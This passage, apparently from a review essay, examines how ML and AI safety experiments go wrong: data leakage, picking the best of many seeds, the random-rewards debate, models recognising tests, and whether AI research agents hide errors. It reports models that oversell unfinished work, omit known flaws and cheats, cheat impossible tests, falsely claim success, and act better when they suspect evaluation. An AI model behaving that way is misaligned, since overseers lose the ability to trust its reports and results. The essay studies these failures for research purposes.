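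Combining many studies doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging reduces random errors, while leakage usually pushes scores in the same direction. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) examined a meta-analysis that concluded that brain scans predict the outcome of depression treatment better than clinical information does. According to Samsonau, they found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of its MRI studies.

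Even an estimate of leakage can be confounded. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain tumour classification, first reported that leakage had added less than half a point to its accuracy. That estimate compared leaked test images with unleaked ones, but the two groups also came from different sources. The study later trained the same models on the same images, changing only how it split them, and found that leakage had inflated accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

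If a safety team generates 5,000 transcripts from 50 scenarios and splits them at random, a probe can score well on the test set by recognizing scenarios it saw in training. The team should hold out whole scenarios, much as a medical study should hold out whole patients, preferably including some scenarios that a different person wrote.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared many kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Roth ran each analysis once correctly and once with a deliberate leak, then compared the two AUCs. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

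| Leak | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the columns with the test rows included | 0.000 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Ignoring time order, in 14 datasets with real dates | 0.023 |
| Trying 10 configurations and keeping the best on the test set | 0.040 |

Rescaling with the test rows included is a standard textbook example of leakage, but it made no difference. Samsonau's linter is therefore most thorough at catching the leakage that matters least, since leakage in data preparation was the only kind it always caught in the human-labelled notebooks.

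Roth's averages don't guarantee that a particular leak is harmless. His experiments on data preparation didn't include filling in missing values, the step that went wrong in most of the civil war papers. His paper is also a single-author preprint on tabular data, and he leaves open whether the results extend to text or images.

Part of the 0.040 increase must reflect a better model. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one chosen at random, and some configurations are better than others. The increase was still 0.039 in datasets cut to 10,000 rows, where luck should matter much less. Tuning a new method this way while leaving the rival untuned would still mislead readers, because the rival might have gained just as much from tuning.

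### Picking the best of many runs

Luck alone can produce a convincing improvement. Suppose a method's score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores follow a bell curve. The expected best of k runs is

E[best] = μ + c(k) × σ

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 runs, c is about 1.87, so the best run beats the average by 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points with no real improvement.

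| Runs | c(k) | Expected gain when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

If a team compares its best run out of 20 with a single run of an equally good baseline, the team's method will win 20 times out of 21.

Few researchers do this as crudely as the example suggests. More often, somebody tries a few prompts, model layers and thresholds, checks the test score each time, and keeps what worked. A person can check the score twenty times in an afternoon, and a research agent can check it many more times. Similar choices tend to produce similar scores, so twenty variants may offer fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky result, but the selected score is still biased.

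In mathematics tests for language models, σ is often much larger than 2. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. With σ = 5, the best of 20 runs would beat the average by about 9 points. The standard deviations are large partly because the tests have so few questions. AIME 2024, from an American mathematics competition, has only 30, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

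Asking each question several times reduces the noise in a model's score, but not enough. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for an unchanged model, Qwen3-1.7B, under three evaluation seeds. On one competition, the model scored 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1%, with each score averaged over eight attempts per question. Across four competitions together, the scores ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

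Roth also measured seed picking, but got inconsistent results. Choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.045 to the AUC in one experiment and 0.016 in another, which used random forests, a method that relies on chance. It added nothing with logistic regression, which gives the same answer whatever the seed. The overall effect had nearly vanished by 5,000 rows.

Error bars don't necessarily protect against this. Many researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts and test on each in turn after training on the rest. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence interval from this procedure contained the score on a large separate test set only 55% of the time. The usual formula treats the five results as independent, although their training sets overlap heavily.

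The standard solution is to make every choice on a separate validation set and use the test set once. If it is too late for that, the researcher can rerun the winning version with new seeds and report the average.

### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, researchers trained a language model with random rewards, and its mathematics score rose by more than 20 points. The debate that followed was about a weak baseline, possible leakage and at least two confounds.

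In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the tokens in rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a random choice between 1 and 0, with equal odds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accurate rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, and random rewards by 21.4.

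A random reward is a good control because it contains no information about which answers are correct. Here it raised the model's benchmark score by slightly more than 20 points. If another team had reported a 20-point gain from a new reward with the same model and benchmark, readers would naturally have concluded that the reward taught the model some mathematics, but the gain would not have been evidence of that. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2, so a test on a second family would have revealed the problem.

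Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far each training update can change the model. The algorithm calculates the ratio r between a token's new probability and its old one, and it restricts further changes to that probability when r leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With random rewards, the updates cancel out on average while r is inside the range. On average, they raise the token's probability when r is below the range and lower it when r is above.

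For a token with a probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit and the downward push never occurs. Random rewards can therefore strengthen behavior that the model already produces with high probability.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math had a habit of reasoning in code without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

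Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that clipping favours confident tokens but argue that the model was confident because it had been trained on the answers. Much of the training text comes from the internet, where benchmark problems and their solutions are widely available. Training on benchmark material is called contamination, a form of leakage. To look for it, the team gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

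| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, without having read the whole question. It is hard to explain that without memorisation.

Establishing whether memorisation also explains the gains is harder. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They concluded that contamination, rather than the model's mathematical strength, was responsible for the original gains.

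That conclusion seems too strong, because the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations instead of competition problems, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses. A habit of reasoning in code might be less useful there. A better test would use new problems of the same type as the old ones. AIME 2025 comes closer, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the gains largely vanished on it. But AIME 2025 has 30 questions and is a different test from MATH-500, so this result isn't conclusive either.

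Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection: the scores before training were too low. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including that of Shao and colleagues, and compared the reported starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had substantially underreported the baseline. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. Much of the apparent learning could have been the model getting used to the answer format, which a better prompt would achieve without training. (They concede that some comparisons were not entirely fair, because the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples.)

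Wu and colleagues found the same weakness. Qwen's chat template substantially lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the gain from training only restored the performance the model had without the template.

The team behind the original experiment then reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4%, more than any existing prompt it tried. If filler text does nearly as much as a training run, the original baseline was a poor measure of what the model could do. In the abstract of its revised paper, from February 2026, the team warns that large gains on Qwen models can appear without genuine improvement in capability.

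The sides therefore agree on the practical lesson but not on the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports memorisation and describes a circuit that retrieves stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, roughly how varied its outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on how much initial training a model has had, since early checkpoints barely improve even with accurate rewards. *Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

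A safety team could easily make the same mistake. If it rewards a small open model for honest answers and the honesty score rises, the model may have become more honest or just learned to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Training a second copy with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

### Models that recognise a test

Some confounds arise mainly in safety research because the model being tested may respond to the testing. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a safety test may behave differently in use, whereas a mathematics problem is the same in an exam or at work.

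Models can often tell evaluations from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, published in 2025, Needham and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it.

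An invented example shows how recognition can distort a comparison. A model secretly breaks its instructions in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 1% when it suspects a test. Before safety training, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so the measured rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

The training makes the model better at spotting tests and changes nothing else. It now suspects a test in 90% of runs:

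0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

In real use, where the model detects no signs of a test, its rate of misconduct stayed at 10% after the training, although the team reports a drop of more than three-quarters.

Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran into a version of this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and acknowledged that it could explain part of the improvement.

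Making tests more realistic should reduce the problem, though it is hard to know when a test is realistic enough. A model that never mentions a test in its reasoning may not have recognized it, or may have recognized it without writing that down.

### Deception detectors without reliable labels

To score a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have such examples.

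A false statement is fairly easy to identify, but deception also requires some intention to mislead. A model may say something false because it is mistaken, is playing a character, or has picked up a pattern of speech with no aim behind it. Researchers often get deceptive examples by instructing a model to lie, but following that instruction may be quite unlike deceiving the person who gave it.

The choice of labels can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a team labels 500 transcripts deceptive and 500 honest. In 400 of the "deceptive" ones, the model is role-playing on request, and in only 100 is it really trying to mislead its user. A detector that identifies real deception perfectly flags only those 100, so its accuracy is 60%. A detector that flags both role-play and deception scores 100%, so the team would discard the better detector.

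The second detector would then raise false alarms in use whenever a model wrote fiction. The published probes that Gupta and colleagues tested made similar errors, flagging sarcasm and actors' lines. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda judge several ways around the problem useful but insufficient on their own. Their argument shows that a high score on such data is poor evidence that a detector works, but it doesn't show that existing detectors fail.

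### Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A jailbreak defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail against a new attack designed to defeat it.

A safety benchmark may also largely measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined dozens of language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A developer could improve on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

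When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, a higher score is weak evidence for a safety method unless the comparison holds capability constant, for example by applying the method to only one of two identical copies of a model. The benchmark may still be useful. Some safety properties may improve with ability, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognize the harm in it.

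These problems extend well beyond safety research. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the property being measured, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. For the rest, readers could not tell directly whether one model's lead over another was larger than the difference a new random seed could make.

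## The case that AI authorship makes invalid experiments more common and harder to see

People made most of the mistakes described so far. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research agents could make the problem worse, even without trying to deceive anyone. The argument concerns a plan in which developers use today's agents to study the alignment of the next generation, use that generation to study the one after it, and hand over more of the work each time.

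At every step, someone has to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for this decision an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They worry that this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong.

The argument rests on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no exact criterion for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can check whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment depends on at least two hard-to-supervise tasks: judging what can be learned about a deployed model from a proxy, and combining many uncertain results that may share a mistake. Agents that learn these tasks from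 human judgements will pick up the flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws will then check the agents' work.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has this problem too, but they give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to find: agents learn to win human approval, they make mistakes unlike human ones, their results are more strongly correlated, they produce a lot of research, and they may come to rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. On error rates, they claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

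### Training for approval

Developers train agents partly on human ratings. Raters can penalise only the errors they notice, so the errors that remain after training should mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

Invented numbers show how research could get worse while appearing to improve. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones.

| Errors per 100 experiments | Visible | Hidden | Total | Caught | Surviving |
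|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 15 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Agents | 2 | 12 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

The surviving errors are:

- Human authors: 15 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 6
- Agents: 2 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.9 = 11

The agents make fewer errors in total than people did, but reviewers find only 3 of them, compared with 14 before. A laboratory that judged its agents by the errors reviewers found would think them far more careful than people, even though nearly twice as many errors now get past review.

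This result depends on the 12 hidden errors, though. If the agents made 2 visible errors and the same 5 hidden ones as people, only 4.7 would survive and the agents would be an improvement. The break-even point is about 6.4 hidden errors. For agents to do worse than people, they must therefore make more hidden errors, not just have a larger share of their errors hidden.

Could training for approval have that effect? Suppose that when an agent attempts some difficult kind of experiment, 10 attempts in 100 are sound, 60 contain a visible error and 30 a hidden one. Reviewers catch errors at the same rates as before, and each round of training changes the mix in proportion to approval:

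new share ∝ old share × approval rate

The outcome depends on how often reviewers approve sound work:

| Rounds of training | Sound / hidden error, if reviewers approve all sound work | Sound / hidden error, if they approve 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% |
| 1 | 23% / 63% | 20% / 66% |
| 2 | 29% / 70% | 20% / 78% |
| 11 | 52% / 48% | 8% / 92% |

Whether reviewers approve all sound work or only 80% of it, the share of work with hidden errors more than doubles in the first round, because it takes over much of the share that visible errors lose. If reviewers approve all sound work, it still has a slight advantage over work with hidden errors (100% approved against 90%) and eventually gets ahead. If they approve only 80% of it, work with hidden errors has the advantage. Approval could easily be that low, since a sound experiment may have a duller result and more caveats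 than a flawed one.

So in the long run, approval training favours hidden errors over sound work only where reviewers approve flawed work more often than sound work. Bowkis and colleagues assume this holds for much of alignment research, but they don't measure it. Real training is also more complicated than the table. A model might learn good habits on tasks with clear answers and carry them over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but point out that nobody can confirm the transfer without a reliable way to judge the fuzzy work.

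An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows how selection can leave damage just too small for a check to detect. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. An automatic check rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on any of three ability tests. All ten winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, the test of whether a model follows precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They all passed because the check used 200 prompts and could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

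Chen and colleagues disclose this and say the check only rules out a collapse. Drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be noise, even though some of the methods shared a target model and so had the same starting score. The drops may be an ordinary side effect of safety training. But the agents were competing on safety scores, so they had no reason to avoid a loss too small for the check to detect.

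### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, left out problems, or claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, that fell outside ordinary software engineering, or that a program couldn't easily check.

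In one of his examples about experimental validity, he had models build a dataset of questions that took several steps to answer, and the first version leaked an intermediate answer in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the model presented a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the leak immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

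At other times, Greenblatt or a reviewing model objected that an experiment didn't do what the instructions had asked for. The model that had run the experiment often justified keeping it, for example by calling it a control. A reader of the write-up would then mistake the failed experiment for an extra control.

In another case, he asked a model to combine several approaches to a task that rewarded a high score. One of them got its score by cheating. The model knew this and confirmed it when asked, but hadn't pointed it out, so he wasted time merging and tuning the mixture. Separate AI reviewers helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them too.

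Greenblatt guesses that training is the cause. If graders can't easily check a task, a model may get more reward by skipping the parts where it might visibly fail and not mentioning that it skipped them. He doesn't think the models were intentionally sabotaging the work, and says it is often unclear whether a particular failure was misalignment or incompetence. His account fits the approval argument well, but he inferred the cause from the models' behaviour, without seeing how Anthropic had graded them.

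Greenblatt's account is also one person's experience, and he doesn't count how often each failure occurred over all his work. He deliberately pushed the models to their limits and often let them run for long periods unsupervised, and he expects far fewer problems in closely supervised programming. Anthropic has since released newer models. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced on tasks equally hard relative to the models' abilities, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear.

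He was less hopeful about work on which human experts disagree. He called the future he expected "Slopolis", where highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good and is hard to grade. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice than to fix subtle failures in research on aligning very powerful systems.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite test results published by the models' developers. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results show that recent models overclaim under pressure, but they provide little evidence about hidden errors, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could therefore recognise a false claim. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors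 are fairly easy to catch, and the growth of hidden errors is a prediction about harder tasks.

### Mistakes that reviewers wouldn't look for

An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the model can see the file name, it has a strong clue that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake a human researcher is unlikely to make. A reviewer might read every prompt and every line of the scoring code without thinking about the file name.

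Once somebody has thought of this mistake, a program can search for it in every later experiment. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a less obvious version. Models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could reveal to another model that it is being tested, particularly if the two are closely related. No human reviewer would notice those clues by reading the text.

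The file name is a hypothetical example. Unfamiliar mistakes aren't always harder to see, and some stand out because no competent person would make them. Needham and colleagues also found that models can recognise existing tests as tests. It would help to compare how often a model recognises tests written by agents and tests written by people on the same subject matter.

Arguments that people can't evaluate are a more distant problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods for aligning a superhuman system might depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers who can't follow the argument for such a method can't find the errors in it. This matters little for an ordinary probe or jailbreak experiment, which a specialist can follow given enough time.

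Reviewers may be short of time, however, if agents produce far more research than people do. Even at a constant error rate, more studies would contain more errors in total, and hurried reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them. In the invented example above, if reviewers caught only 50% of visible errors and 5% of hidden ones, the errors remaining after review would rise from 11 to 12.4 per 100 experiments for agents and from 6 to 12.25 for human authors. The increase is larger for human authors because more of their errors are visible, and hurried reviewers miss many that they would otherwise catch.

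### Many studies with the same flaw

A safety assessment will usually combine many studies, and their number can be misleading. Suppose five studies all find that a model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five depend on the same false assumption. They will then all be wrong at least once in 20 cases, which is 5,000 times as often.

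Checking the studies one at a time might not reveal the difference. If each study had a further 5.3% chance of being wrong when the shared assumption was true, it would be wrong about 10% of the time, as before. Adding studies that make the same assumption wouldn't help either, because even with fifty of them, the chance that all were wrong would still be 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could fail at once. Papers may also be linked in ways that are harder to spot than a shared theory, because the agents behind them may have the same weights, training data and reward system. If agents start to design the metrics that other agents optimise, a flaw in one metric will spread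 to every study that uses it. Having an agent pick out a few key papers would simplify the assessment, but somebody would have to trust that agent.

Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, an online forum, where one reader replied that people will discount research by AI because they know it is unreliable. Millions of papers by AI agents might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans. On this view, the main harm is weak evidence and wasted effort, and false confidence is less of a danger.

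That is plausible, but the discount has to apply to the whole collection of papers, not just to each one separately. Suppose each paper is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds of safety by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and a hundred would multiply them by about 83 million. Discounting each paper heavily therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence if there are enough papers. But if a shared flaw has a 5% chance of producing the same hundred papers about an unsafe model, together they should multiply the odds by at most 1/0.05 = 20.

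Human research has the same weakness. Another forum reader gave the example of the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The banks estimated its correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, so their models failed together when prices fell. In machine learning, the gradient accumulation bug reached many teams through shared libraries, and several reinforcement learning papers made the same mistake of underreporting baselines.

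Bowkis and colleagues list the shared biases of human reviewers as one source of correlation and claim only that agents add others. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how similar agents' work can be. Their agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

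Shared weights may not be the cause of this convergence, because the agents also read a common survey of the literature, saw one another's results on a leaderboard and could copy one another's code. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which human researchers read too. A language model scored the winning methods at 39 out of 100 for novelty on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, while ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41. These scores measure novelty rather than variety, and teams that use the same method don't necessarily make the same error. A fair comparison would give separate human and AI teams the same question and count how often two teams made the same mistake.

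### Safety research lacks safe corrective feedback

Scientists have often corrected bad judgements by testing an idea again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. This kind of correction works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where claims are harder to test.

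A further difficulty in alignment is that the decisive test may be dangerous. Charlie Griffin writes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (April 2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, that researchers often have to choose between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what the drug does in a person.

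Capability research has reasonably direct and safe tests. A developer who wants a model that makes money can let it trade with imaginary funds, then with real ones, and then perhaps try to raise a company's value. The financial and legal risks grow at each stage, but the developer can usually try again after a failure. Developers can eventually use benchmark scores to answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good. Griffin claims only that the feedback itself isn't what makes such work dangerous, not that the work is safe overall.

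Alignment research may have no comparable series of tests, and a wrong safety assessment of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to try again. Researchers can instead rely on what looks good to human evaluators, but that same signal may reward hidden errors.

How much this matters depends on whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. A reader of Griffin's note replied that progress has been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between successive models. If that continues, researchers can find many mistakes while the consequences are still limited. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They doubt that the same methods will work beyond human level, and studying current models alone can't settle that question.

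The lack of safe feedback also affects some kinds of research more than others. Another team can find a silent bug in a jailbreak evaluation by repeating the work, without anyone having to deploy a dangerous model. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) considers much empirical alignment research to be like normal science, which he thinks people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people check claims mainly by thinking about them.

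Engineers who verify robots and other physical AI systems measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and turn each failure they find into a routine check. One such engineer, replying to Bowkis and colleagues' summary, thought these practices would make part of a safety assessment easier to supervise, although they can't establish that a proxy is relevant or that the list of situations is complete. They would help least with a model that changes its behaviour because someone is measuring it.

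## The case that AI makes invalid experiments easier to catch

Many of the errors described so far lasted because nobody looked closely. The gradient accumulation bug, for example, survived for three years after a researcher first noticed it. Optimists about AI-run research expect close inspection to take little effort in the future. They make three independent arguments: machines can check far more than people do, agents keep fuller records, and researchers can turn much of safety work into tasks with a measurable outcome.

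### Checks that human reviewers rarely have time for

A reviewer for a machine-learning conference usually gets a paper and perhaps a link to its code. Chen (2026) points out in *Review the Code, Not the Story* that reviewers rarely have time to rebuild the software environment, run all the experiments and inspect the baselines. They mostly judge the authors' account of the evidence.

Chen proposes code-first peer review, in which authors submit their code, data, configuration files and baselines, with a short list of claims that names the script and metric behind each one. An AI system controlled by the conference runs the scripts and searches the code for hard-coded results, leakage and tuning on the test set. It then writes a summary for reviewers, which authors can't edit. If authors think the summary is wrong, they have to revise the code or the list of claims, or point to the evidence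 that corrects it.

Chen's hypothetical example involves three claims about a network scheduler. The system finds support for the claim that it shortens delays, but only on synthetic traffic. It marks the throughput claim as partly supported, because one baseline failed at the highest rate of packet loss and there were only three seeds, and the claim that the scheduler works on real 5G networks as unsupported, because no script tests it. A careful human reviewer could make all these points, given the time to go through the repository.

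Nobody has deployed Chen's full system, but one conference has tried a more modest audit. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that agents checked the code behind 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, such as missing code and mismatches between code and paper. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, though some results remained unverified. In repeat audits of those ten papers, the agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

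Only 48 of the 133 checks produced fresh output. A failed check often reveals little about the paper, because the data may be private or the experiment may take longer than the 30 minutes allowed for each check. Three of the 48 checks that did produce output still led the agent to ask for a clarification or repair. The agent called for action on 58% of results when it had the authors' explanations and on 72% when it didn't. The percentages alone don't show whether the explanations prevented false alarms or led the agent to dismiss real concerns.

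Agents can also check papers in bulk. For Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), volunteers had coding agents check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and published logbooks of the agents' findings. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The confirmed faults included a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Some accusations were wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

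AI agents can also recheck old papers. Human reviewers normally see a paper once, before publication, and can look only for the kinds of error they know about at the time. If every paper came with code that runs, agents could fix the gradient accumulation bug, rerun the experiments it affected, and count how many conclusions changed. Large training runs would still be expensive to repeat.

Another possible check is to rewrite the program from scratch and compare the outputs. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which one project used agents to rewrite STAR, a program that matches genetic sequences to their places in a genome. On 10,000 short sequences from yeast, the old and new programs agreed more than 99.8% of the time. A bug in only one program would tend to show up as a disagreement. But a perfect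 rewrite of a confounded experiment would reproduce the wrong conclusion, and the field report found that agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

At present, cheap checks are also unreliable. In *RECLAIM* (2026), three open models reproduced between 10 and 27 of 100 machine-learning papers. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists earlier agents that rated the reproducibility of social science papers for $1 to $2 each. These agents chose the correct rating out of four only 11% to 21% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

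### Auditors with the same blind spot

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but several good auditors can still miss the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four audits catches half of all errors. If the audits are independent, the share of errors that all four miss is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

or about 6%. Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to every auditor. If each audit still catches half of all errors, it must catch 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of the visible ones. Four audits then miss

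0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.714)⁴ ≈ 0.305

or about 30%. Further audits make almost no difference:

| Number of audits | Errors missed if audits are independent | Errors missed if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 30% |

A conference couldn't discover the blind spot by comparing its auditors' findings. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. If there are 100 errors and the blind spot hides 30 of them from both auditors, each auditor will find 50 and they will have about 36 in common. The ecologists' method then gives an estimate of about 70 errors, which leaves out the 30 hidden ones. Planting known errors would help only with the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

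Language models do share errors, at least when they grade text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the errors of k judges, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

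For these nine judges, ρ was 0.391, which gives n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore seems to help, but much of the correlation remains. The judges graded text, so these figures may not apply to auditing code.

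Human reviewers also miss some of the same errors as each other. A machine audit is still worth adding if it catches errors that people miss, even if all machines share the same weaknesses. It is likely to add least when the model doing the audit also wrote the experiment.

### Records that include the failures

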